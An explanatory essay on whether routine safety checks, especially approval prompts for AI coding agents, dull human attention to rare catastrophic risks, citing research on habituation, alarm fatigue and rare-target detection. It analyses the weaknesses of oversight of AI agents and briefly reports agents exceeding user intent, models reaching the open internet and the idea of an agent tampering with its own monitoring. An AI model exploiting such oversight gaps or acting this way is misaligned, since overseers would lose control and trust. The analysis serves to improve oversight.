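# Can recurring low-stakes safety rituals dull attention to rare catastrophic risk?

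## What is a safety ritual, and what would it mean for one to dull attention?

A safety ritual is a safety practice that takes little effort, that people repeat on a schedule or every time they do a task, and that rarely reveals any danger. Examples include a pilot's checklist and the monthly test of a fire alarm. Companies that build artificial intelligence now have many such rituals, partly to guard against tail risks, which are harms that are very unlikely on any one occasion but catastrophic if they happen. One example is an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. The worry is that repeating these small practices dulls the attention people need for rare, large dangers. The more comfortable belief is that people get better at whatever they practice, including safety.

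### A week of checks

Judging roughly from company documents, the most frequent safety ritual in a working week is by far the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) is about to take. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can show one before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, though Anthropic gives no figure for the share that is dangerous. An automated classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now makes these decisions by default for Anthropic's own staff and, since August 2026, for customers on individual and team plans.

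Monitoring alerts are much rarer. Anthropic runs AI monitors over samples of its internal traffic and filters out false positives, and about 50 agent sessions a week reach human reviewers. That figure comes from a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At OpenAI, a similar monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, the trade publication IT Brief Australia reported. About 1,000 sessions, or fewer than one in 10,000, raised a moderate alert. That is also about 50 a week, and many of them came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke the system to misbehave. There were no real cases at the most severe level, which is meant for things like coherent scheming.

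Similarly, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of 481 million old transcripts, about 2%, for closer review to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of the incidents dated from January, but the company did not find it until August.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, recur with model releases. So do system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, the company also publishes a broader Risk Report every three to six months, updates its board each quarter on reports of noncompliance, and commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Some of this is now law. According to Anthropic's summary,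 California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report before it deploys a powerful new model.

These slower checks sometimes find signs of danger. Pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 indicated a large increase in its ability to attack computer systems, and Anthropic held the model back from general release, as the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes. There is also slight evidence that a company can test too often. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy.

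Training and drills are the least publicly documented safety rituals. Anthropic's security plans from 2024 included teaching employees about insider risk. *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes "incident readiness exercises" in a policy that appears to be Anthropic's, but the governance commitments in the policy's July 2026 version list none. One company's entry in the institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) describes at least one full live emergency drill in the past twelve months, though drills by design involve no real danger.

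The most frequent of these practices recurs thousands of times as often as the rarest, which is a reason to distrust any single conclusion about the effects of repetition. A person could plausibly grow numb to a prompt that appears a hundred times a day. Growing numb to an annual drill is much less plausible, though people may well forget what they learned in it.

### Safety work and the safety of work

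A practice can be a ritual and still be useful. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, the safety scientists Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, the activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, the actual prevention of injury. Because prevention is extremely hard to measure, organizations come to treat evidence that the activities took place as evidence that people are safer. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior". They don't recommend dropping it, because an organization that did none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and would then struggle to carry on its business.

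In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) offered a practical way to tell the two apart. They named four things that matter where people do the job: the surroundings, the other people nearby, the way the task gets done and the tools. Everything else helps only if it eventually changes one of those. A safety induction, for instance, has to change what a worker knows, which has to change how the worker acts. A written method statement has no effect until somebody reads it, and Provan had come across a 26-page one for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Organizations produce such things to satisfy inspectors and clients, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. Rae added that safety work sometimes does make a large difference, but it is hard to identify which risk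 assessment or meeting did so. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that even safety professionals often could not state an objective for their own tasks.

A system card is safety work in this sense. For an AI company, the safety of work is whether the model helps to cause a catastrophe. The card affects that only if a test gives a worrying result, someone with authority takes it seriously, and the company changes the model, its safeguards or its release. All three happened in the Mythos 5 case. A card with nothing alarming in it might describe a safe model or weak tests, and readers need other evidence to tell which.

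Safety theater is a narrower and harsher term, for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. The term extends "security theater," which the security technologist Schneier (2009) illustrated in *Beyond Security Theater* with guards who look at photo IDs in office lobbies and National Guard troops who stood in US airports after September 11, 2001 with no bullets in their guns. Much safety work is not theater, because it either works or doesn't make anyone feel safer. Schneier concedes in *In Praise of Security Theater* that theater can be useful when people are more afraid than the facts warrant, because it can bring their feeling of security closer to reality. It becomes harmful when people feel safer than they are. This is a particular concern with tail risks, because a long period without a disaster gives people little evidence to correct that feeling.

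### Ten dangers in ten thousand items

Any check that sorts items into "stop" and "let through" has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. Stopping a dangerous item is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Stopping a harmless item is a false alarm, and letting a harmless item through is the other correct outcome. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of inspected items that are actually dangerous.

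The experiment behind Anthropic's decision on approval prompts gives realistic detection rates. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded test, which places a known danger among routine items to measure detection. Only 143 testers refused the command, a hit rate of 13.6%, while the automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to lose.

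The table applies those hit rates to 10,000 items, ten of them dangerous. It also uses an assumed refusal rate of 3% on harmless items for both reviewers. The 3% is a stand-in, taken from the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use, for any reason. Anthropic gives no matching figure for the classifier.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Harmless items let through |
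|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9,990 |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers | about 1 | about 9 | 300 | 9,690 |
| Catches 89% of dangers | about 9 | about 1 | 300 | 9,690 |

The reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, more often than either of the others. Accuracy is therefore a nearly worthless measure of vigilance when danger is rare, and so is a low count of incidents. The best reviewer's 309 refusals include nine real dangers, so a person who follows up every refusal finds nothing about 97 times in 100. If *p* is the prevalence, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged items that are truly dangerous is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If the prevalence falls to one item in 10,000 and the reviewer's hit and false alarm rates stay the same, that share drops from about 3% to 0.3%. It is fairly reasonable for people who get such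 a stream of alerts to conclude that alerts mean nothing, but that conclusion also leads them to let a real danger through.

### Four ways a ritual could do harm

"Dulling attention" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

People may stop noticing a safety ritual through habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this effect "approval fatigue" when it happens with approval prompts. Alarm fatigue is the same problem in hospitals and control rooms, where people respond slowly or not at all to alarms after many that needed no action. Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows. It differs slightly from alarm fatigue because it can happen at a quiet screen with no alarms.

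Evidence for habituation would be that the same people catch fewer seeded dangers after many harmless exposures than after a few, and catch more again once the warning changes. Steady detection would count against it, as would poor detection from the first prompt, which suggests that people never knew what to look for. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which to some extent fits both habituation and poor detection from the start. But each session contained only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers. Repetition within the session also doesn't explain why testers missed 83% at the start. The 97% approval rate is even weaker evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer of the items in the table would approve 99.9%.

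A second possibility is that people keep paying attention but draw the wrong lesson. Each clean result makes danger look a little less likely, and after enough of them a safety standard starts to seem excessive. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) calls this false assurance from prior success. The paper connects it to normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster followed, and warns that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Its argument rests on three accidents, chosen because they were disasters with thorough investigations, and it acknowledges that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. Because a clean record is some evidence of safety, the signs of overreaction would be estimates of risk that fall further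 than the tests justify, or thresholds that a company relaxes with no new evidence beyond the clean record. If staff kept their estimates steady, or routinely asked whether the test could have caught the problem, that would count against this explanation.

A safety check can give people confidence without knowledge, a property that safety researchers call probative blindness. The fault then lies in the check, however well people reason from its results. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with access at roughly 50,000. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so no flagged conversation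 could reach a reviewer, and the absence of flags was no evidence that the conversations were safe. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a later review of the stored transcripts found 62 flagged ones outside red-teaming but no evidence of concerning misuse, and Anthropic raised its earlier rating of the risk. This incident shows that a check can fail in this way, but not that such failures are common. There would be stronger evidence that they are common if checks regularly missed planted faults while the people relying on them grew more confident. Evidence against it would be checks that find planted faults, and confidence that drops when a check turns out to be weak.

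In the last route, a ritual takes hours that may come out of work on larger hazards, even if nobody's attention lapses. Schneier complains that security theater "consumes resources that could better be spent elsewhere", and safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for safety work that takes time and attention without making operations safer. The complaint assumes that the freed hours would go to something more important, but they might go to shipping the product sooner. One test is whether an organization that drops a minor practice moves the time to major hazards and then finds more of them. If none of the time moves there, the ritual at worst wasted time that would not have gone to major hazards anyway.

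### The case for repetition

The opposing claim is that repetition builds skill and habit. People who have rehearsed an emergency don't have to work out the steps during one, and they still carry out an automatic check when they are tired and not thinking about catastrophe. Research on high-reliability organizations, which sustain strong safety performance in hazardous work, offers some support. Organizational practices can sometimes keep performance high even where technical components are unreliable, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. But that finding is about actively managing known weaknesses, and repetition is only one part of that. The paper also warns against treating a safety culture as a component that one can install.

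Anthropic argues in its policy that public, recurring goals act as a "forcing function" for safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. If so, a ritual can protect attention to tail risks by setting aside regular time for them, even if the people who fill in the report find it dull.

This claim would gain support if people with more practice handled the rare event itself better, preferably in a version they had not rehearsed. Faster completion of the ritual would not count. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates the difference, since its operators had trained for the anomalies they expected and, as Barkett and colleagues recount, the combination that occurred fell outside that training.

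Habituation and habit are also more alike than the debate suggests, because both lead a person to act without much thought. This helps when the right response is the same every time, as when a crew runs through the steps of an evacuation. It does not help with approval prompts, where the right response is "yes" thousands of times before it is "no" once.

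## Do people stop noticing warnings and approval requests they see every day?

An approval prompt has almost every feature that makes a response fade quickly. It is frequent, mild and nearly identical each time, and usually nothing bad happens whatever the person clicks. Psychologists have studied this fading, called habituation, for more than 80 years, and they agree much more on its characteristics than on its causes.

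### How a response fades

Thompson and Spencer compiled the standard list of habituation's features in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote the revised version in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. As a stimulus repeats, the response to it shrinks, often steeply at first and then more slowly, until it levels off. Frequent repetition speeds this up. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly returns, but after several rounds of repetition and rest it fades faster than before. Weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones, and very intense stimuli may never lose it. A sufficiently different stimulus still gets a response. A surprise can also revive the response to the old stimulus, though the same surprise works less well each time.

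Even after a response has reached its lowest level, further exposures may delay its recovery. If that carries over to approval prompts, a developer who stopped reading them months ago would need a longer break from them than one who stopped last week.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues favor the psychologist Allan Wagner's model, in which the mind represents a stimulus with many small elements, each inactive, active or temporarily unavailable. In their simulation, a brief stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each moment afterwards, 10% of the active elements become unavailable, but only 2% of the unavailable ones return to the inactive state, where a new stimulus could activate them. Because this return is slow, a second stimulus 32 moments later produces a peak only about half as high. Rest reverses this part of the decline. The other part lasts longer because the surroundings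 become associated with the stimulus. Someone who sits down at their usual desk already partly expects the usual prompt, which weakens the response to even the first one of the day. This would explain why a break restores only part of the response, but the evidence is only that the simulation fits known facts well, and other models might fit them too.

Much of the research behind the list concerns reflexes, such as the startle response in rats. Approving a command, however, is a decision, and a person could barely glance at a prompt and still refuse a bad one. The case therefore needs evidence both that attention fades and that people then do the wrong thing.

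### Security warnings in a scanner and on a phone

The closest research to approval prompts comes largely from a group at Brigham Young University, which scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. The group used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that.

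It's less clear whether people get used to warnings faster than to other things on a screen. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) reported that people habituated more to security warnings than to ordinary software images. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) did not find this. They showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, six times each. Warnings produced more activity in some brain regions, but activity declined similarly for both with repetition. Activity rose in a network that researchers associate with inattention, which Kirwan and colleagues interpreted as mind-wandering. So people may respond more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens at first, but that response still seems to weaken with repetition.

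In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked how attention to warnings declined over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner on five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four varying forms, with a warning symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the box jiggle or grow. The average number of fixations (points where the eyes settled) fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to about 7.4 on the last. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repeat of a warning, and overnight they rose by about 0.37, roughly half of the day's loss. Attention to the varying warnings fell more slowly but did not recover any better overnight.

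To find out whether people also acted differently, the same researchers ran a three-week field test. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday on their own phones. Before starting, the students had to pass a quiz on four permissions they should never accept, such as letting an app charge purchases to their credit card. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw just under five permission warnings a day on average. Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Students whose warnings changed appearance each time also refused 87% at the start, but still refused 76% at the end.

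In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% when the warning stayed the same and by about 1.2% when it varied. Students saw about 70 warnings each over the three weeks, enough for these small decreases to add up to a large difference.

This is probably the best evidence that repetition itself makes people less careful, since the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random and showed warnings at a realistic rate. Students may instead have correctly learned that the warnings were false alarms, because nobody came to any harm by installing a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was just as true for the students with varying warnings, who stayed more careful, so the lack of consequences cannot by itself explain the 21-point gap between the groups. The varied warnings probably weren't just more alarming either,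 because both groups started at the same level. But the lack of consequences could still explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing. They may also have grown bored with the assignment or habituated to the variations.

The test is also weak evidence about rare dangers, because more than a third of the warnings (2,695 of 7,248) listed a risky permission, so students had regular practice at refusing.

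*From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reported two earlier experiments in which warnings that changed appearance held attention better than conventional ones. The researchers scanned 25 people in the first and tracked the mouse movements of 80 people using their own computers in the second. Most of this evidence comes from overlapping teams, and participants in the scanner and app-store studies were mostly young adults at universities. It would be much more convincing for approval prompts if independent researchers replicated it with professional developers.

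### Numb to a warning on its first appearance

A more worrying possibility for tail risks is that people ignore a new warning because it resembles something they have grown used to. Psychologists call this generalization. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested it in *The Fog of Warnings*. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, people had to dismiss a routine notice about their score.

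Most of them also got a single browser security message, such as a request to install an add-on. The researchers randomly showed it either after the first picture, when the person had seen no routine notices, or after the fifteenth, when the person had dismissed 14. People who saw it later paid less attention to it, judging by their mouse movements, and were less likely to choose the safe option. The size of the effect depended on how closely the message resembled the routine notices.

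Tiredness could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. Tired people would react slowly to the duck too, whereas people who had only habituated to notices would react to it normally. The researchers concluded that fatigue was not responsible. However, the task took about five minutes and paid $1.50, and participants believed that wrong or late answers would reduce their bonus. People may well take more care over a message that interrupts their own work.

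A later paper by the same group, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), found the carry-over again in two field experiments and one fMRI study. According to the paper, the effect may occur even in people who can consciously tell a security warning from an ordinary notification. Making the warnings look different reduced the effect, as did making people respond to them differently.

Approval prompts usually have neither kind of difference. A request to delete a production database can appear in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to run a routine test. If generalization works for coding agents as it did for browsers, developers could be numb to a catastrophic request before they ever see one. Telling them such requests exist might not help.

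### Alarms in a children's hospital

Even when patients' safety is at stake, nurses respond more slowly after hearing many alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, observed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Patient monitors sounded 5,070 alarms, about one every two and a half minutes. In the intensive care unit, 87.1% of the clinical alarms needed no action, and on the ordinary ward 99.0% needed none. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

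Alarm fatigue could explain this, as Bonafide and colleagues say, but they also call for studies that account for workload. A nurse whose monitors keep sounding is likely to be busy. Some of the delay may also reflect good judgment, for example if a nurse has just checked a restless child whose sensor keeps slipping. Nobody randomly assigned nurses to noisy or quiet shifts, so the link is weaker evidence of habituation than the app-store test, even though the setting is much more realistic.

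A later study by Bonafide's group found that nurses' response times grew by 15% with every hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If the increases compound, response times would triple over eight hours. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than recent exposure, in which case short breaks may not solve the problem.

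In the same study, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use rules of thumb to judge which alarms might signal a threat to life. Despite alarm fatigue, nurses could evidently still tell many urgent alarms from the rest. But they could do so only because something distinguished those alarms, such as the sound, the display or what they knew about the patient. If a dangerous case and a harmless one had produced the same signal, nurses would have had to investigate both to tell them apart.

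Even hospital alarms signal real trouble fairly often compared with how rarely a catastrophe occurs. Hospitalized children outside intensive care generate up to 152 alarms per patient per day, and as few as 1% are clinically important, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019). At those rates, a nurse would still encounter about one or two important alarms per patient per day, while a reviewer watching for an AI catastrophe might never encounter one in an entire career.

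The harm to patients is harder to measure. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious patient-safety events involving alarms. This supports the idea that alarm fatigue can kill, but a count of accidents leaves out the cases where staff with alarm fatigue still responded in time.

### The commands that testers approved

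The most direct evidence about AI companies is Anthropic's August 2026 seeded test, in which paid testers refused 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands and an automated classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
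| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table roughly shows how much a person would add as a second check behind the classifier. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only about 5% of them. The two checks were far from independent, probably because commands that a model misclassifies as harmless often look harmless to a person too. The 5% figure is imprecise because it is based on only six refusals, and a person who was looking for dangerous commands might add a lot more. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

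Testers' refusals fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, while the classifier's rate stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize. But the early and late figures come from different testers, and Anthropic doesn't say how the research vendor chose the moment for the swap. It also doesn't say how many testers got past 50 prompts; if 100 did, the 5% would be five people.

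The study also had nothing like the yellow duck to distinguish habituation from other explanations. Testers who had approved 50 harmless commands may have habituated to the prompt, but they may also have been tired, or have come to trust the agent because it had done nothing wrong. Those explanations call for different remedies. Changing the look of the prompt might help with habituation, but would do little to make someone more careful if they had decided that the agent was reliable.

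Earlier experiments make it more plausible that habituation is part of the explanation. Vance and colleagues (2018) describe two experiments in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog box many times and then changed its message. In the first, only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three. Both numbers are close to Anthropic's, but this is partly coincidence, because noticing changed text is easier than recognizing a dangerous command.

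Developers at work might do better or worse than these testers. A developer with months of unsaved work at stake would presumably read more carefully than testers who had nothing to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and developers may see hundreds of prompts a day for months.

There is some evidence that people also catch real dangers. In its earlier post on building auto mode, the feature that runs the classifier, Anthropic described testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of these cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time. The classifier missed 17% of the 52, somewhat worse than the 11% it missed in the later study. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully,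 though nobody knows how many users do.

### What a 97% approval rate can tell us

Anthropic describes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but a high rate doesn't by itself show inattention. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its classifier, which can't become fatigued, blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, effectively approving 99.6%. The post that reported those tests put the approval rate among users at 93%. The rise to 97% might reflect growing fatigue, or it might reflect better models that propose fewer bad commands.

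Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. This fits the idea that people engage with requests that are less frequent and differ each time. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another solution, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A fair test would compare how often people catch similarly serious faults in plans and in single commands.

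Repeated prompts may do more damage by leading people to turn them off than by dulling their attention. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. An inattentive reviewer still has a small chance of catching a catastrophic command, but only if a prompt appears. Fatigue is only one possible cause, since some users may have turned the prompts off on the first day because they dislike waiting.

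Anthropic compared manual approval with the classifier in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how much harm each session contained. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, against 2.4% of those with the classifier. I would not put much weight on this gap. Users choose between the two modes, and people who do riskier work may be more likely to insist on approving each step. The sample also leaves out every session that the safety systems failed to flag.

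Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. A result of 143 against 937 is too lopsided for modest bias to explain, but Anthropic's interest is still a reason to want the missing details about session length and an independent replication.

It is still unclear why the testers started at only 17%, when the students in the app-store test at first refused 87% of risky apps. The testers may already have been numb from years of clicking through similar boxes, as generalization would predict, but the students had probably clicked through just as many. Unlike the testers, the students knew exactly which four permissions to refuse, and more than a third of their warnings contained one of them. Rarity can cause misses even when people are fresh and trying hard, so varying the look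 of a prompt would probably solve only part of the problem.

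## Why do people who are trying hard still miss rare dangers?

The students in the app-store test often had a risky app to refuse. Most safety checks give people much less practice at spotting danger. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer find three or four cancers per thousand women, and someone who reviews an AI agent's actions may go months without seeing a dangerous one. Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of dangers, even when nobody hurries them and they know what to look for. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

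### Searching for tools

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that somewhat resembled luggage X-rays, and each image stayed on screen until they answered. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review from Wolfe's laboratory.

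One early objection was that people saw the tools but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Ten people did a similar search, and another ten did the same search with an extra key that reversed their previous answer. Without the extra key, people missed 10% of tools when tools appeared in 50% of searches, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. With the key, the miss rates were 4% and 10%. People also slowed down just after a miss, though nobody had told them about it, which suggests they often knew they had made a mistake.

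This explains some of the misses but probably not all of them. The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% with the extra key, and ten people are too few to show that the rise was only chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes later eye-tracking research in which people often never looked directly at a rare target, and sometimes looked straight at one and rejected it. Even the hasty misses matter for approval prompts, because a developer who realizes half a second too late that a command deletes a database may be unable to undo the approval.

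Detection seems to get much worse when targets are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analyzed an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The relationship was logarithmic, so detection fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. Players may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like, and they had little at stake.

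The game also suggests that the frequency of each kind of danger matters, as well as the overall frequency. A reviewer who regularly catches careless file deletions could still be very poor at spotting something much rarer, such as an agent tampering with its own monitoring. But there is little experimental evidence on events that rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results, notes that most studies of rare targets used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and relatively few went below 1%.

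### Cancers slipped into a clinic

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence on experts. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

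The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue, fairly persuasively, that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But their argument doesn't address the consequences of false alarms. A false alarm in the laboratory sent no healthy woman for further tests, so the radiologists were freer to be suspicious there, which may explain some of the gap.

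Evans and colleagues also report some contrary evidence from a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated diseased cases from healthy ones. When Gur's group reanalyzed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. The two studies are compatible if rarity mostly changes how much evidence people demand before they call something cancer. Wolfe's group has found similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners, so the effect isn't confined to amateurs or to mammograms.

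When a radiologist misses a cancer, it was there in the image, but a defect in an AI agent's work may not show up without the right check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants checked the agents' work, but not in the way that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they caught few defects as on the others. Research on visual search therefore probably explains only part of why overseeing an agent is hard.

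### When it pays to say "safe"

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes two reasons for a miss. A reviewer may be bad at telling dangerous items from harmless ones, or may demand too much evidence before raising an alarm. Rarity seems mainly to increase the evidence people demand, and it also leads them to stop searching sooner.

The amount of evidence a reviewer ought to demand depends on the prevalence and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the reviewer notices something odd about an item. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that oddity would be if the item were dangerous than if it were harmless. Let *p* be the prevalence, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the item through risks a miss, and the expected cost is proportional to *p* × *M* × the probability of the oddity in a dangerous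 item. Stopping it risks a false alarm, and that expected cost is proportional to (1 − *p*) × *F* × the probability of the oddity in a harmless item. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a prevalence of 50% it is 1, so the reviewer should choose whichever answer the evidence favors. At a prevalence of one in a thousand it is 999, and the reviewer should let an item through even if the evidence favors danger by 500 to one. But if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at the same prevalence falls to 999/10,000, or about 0.1. The reviewer should then stop an item even if the evidence favors "harmless" by nearly ten to one.

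The table shows how each threshold would sort a million items, a thousand of them dangerous. In this model, suspiciousness follows a bell curve for both dangerous and harmless items, and dangerous items look more suspicious by two standard deviations on average. Each false alarm counts as a loss of one unit.

| Threshold | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
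|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 993 | 4 | 997 | 9.9 million |
| 1 | 159 | 158,500 | 158,700 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 16 | 559,800 | 559,800 | 0.7 million |

When the possible harms are minor, the reviewer who almost always says "safe" produces by far the smallest losses, despite missing more than 99% of the dangers. If the dangers were typos in internal documents, for example, there would be no reason to want a more vigilant reviewer. When a miss is a catastrophe, the same habit leads to about 14 times the losses of the most suspicious reviewer. A person who learned to say "safe" on thousands of small matters, where it was efficient, could easily keep doing so when a miss would be catastrophic.

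However, the most suspicious reviewer stops more than half of all harmless items, which no company would tolerate for long. So many false alarms would also recreate the conditions for alarm fatigue. Telling people to be more careful can move them from one row of the table to another, but it can't give them both few misses and few false alarms. For that, they need evidence that separates dangerous items from harmless ones more clearly.

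Experts shift their threshold much less than the equal-cost formula implies. Applying the same bell-curve model to the error rates that Evans and colleagues reported gives the radiologists a threshold of about 0.6 in the laboratory and about 1.2 in the clinic. Their threshold roughly doubled, whereas the ideal threshold with equal costs would have risen 99-fold. At a prevalence of 1%, a threshold of 1.2 suits someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, so the radiologists apparently gave misses extra weight, though perhaps not enough. They also appear somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, which a change of threshold can't explain. These estimates are rough because they pool different readers and rest on only 100 cases.

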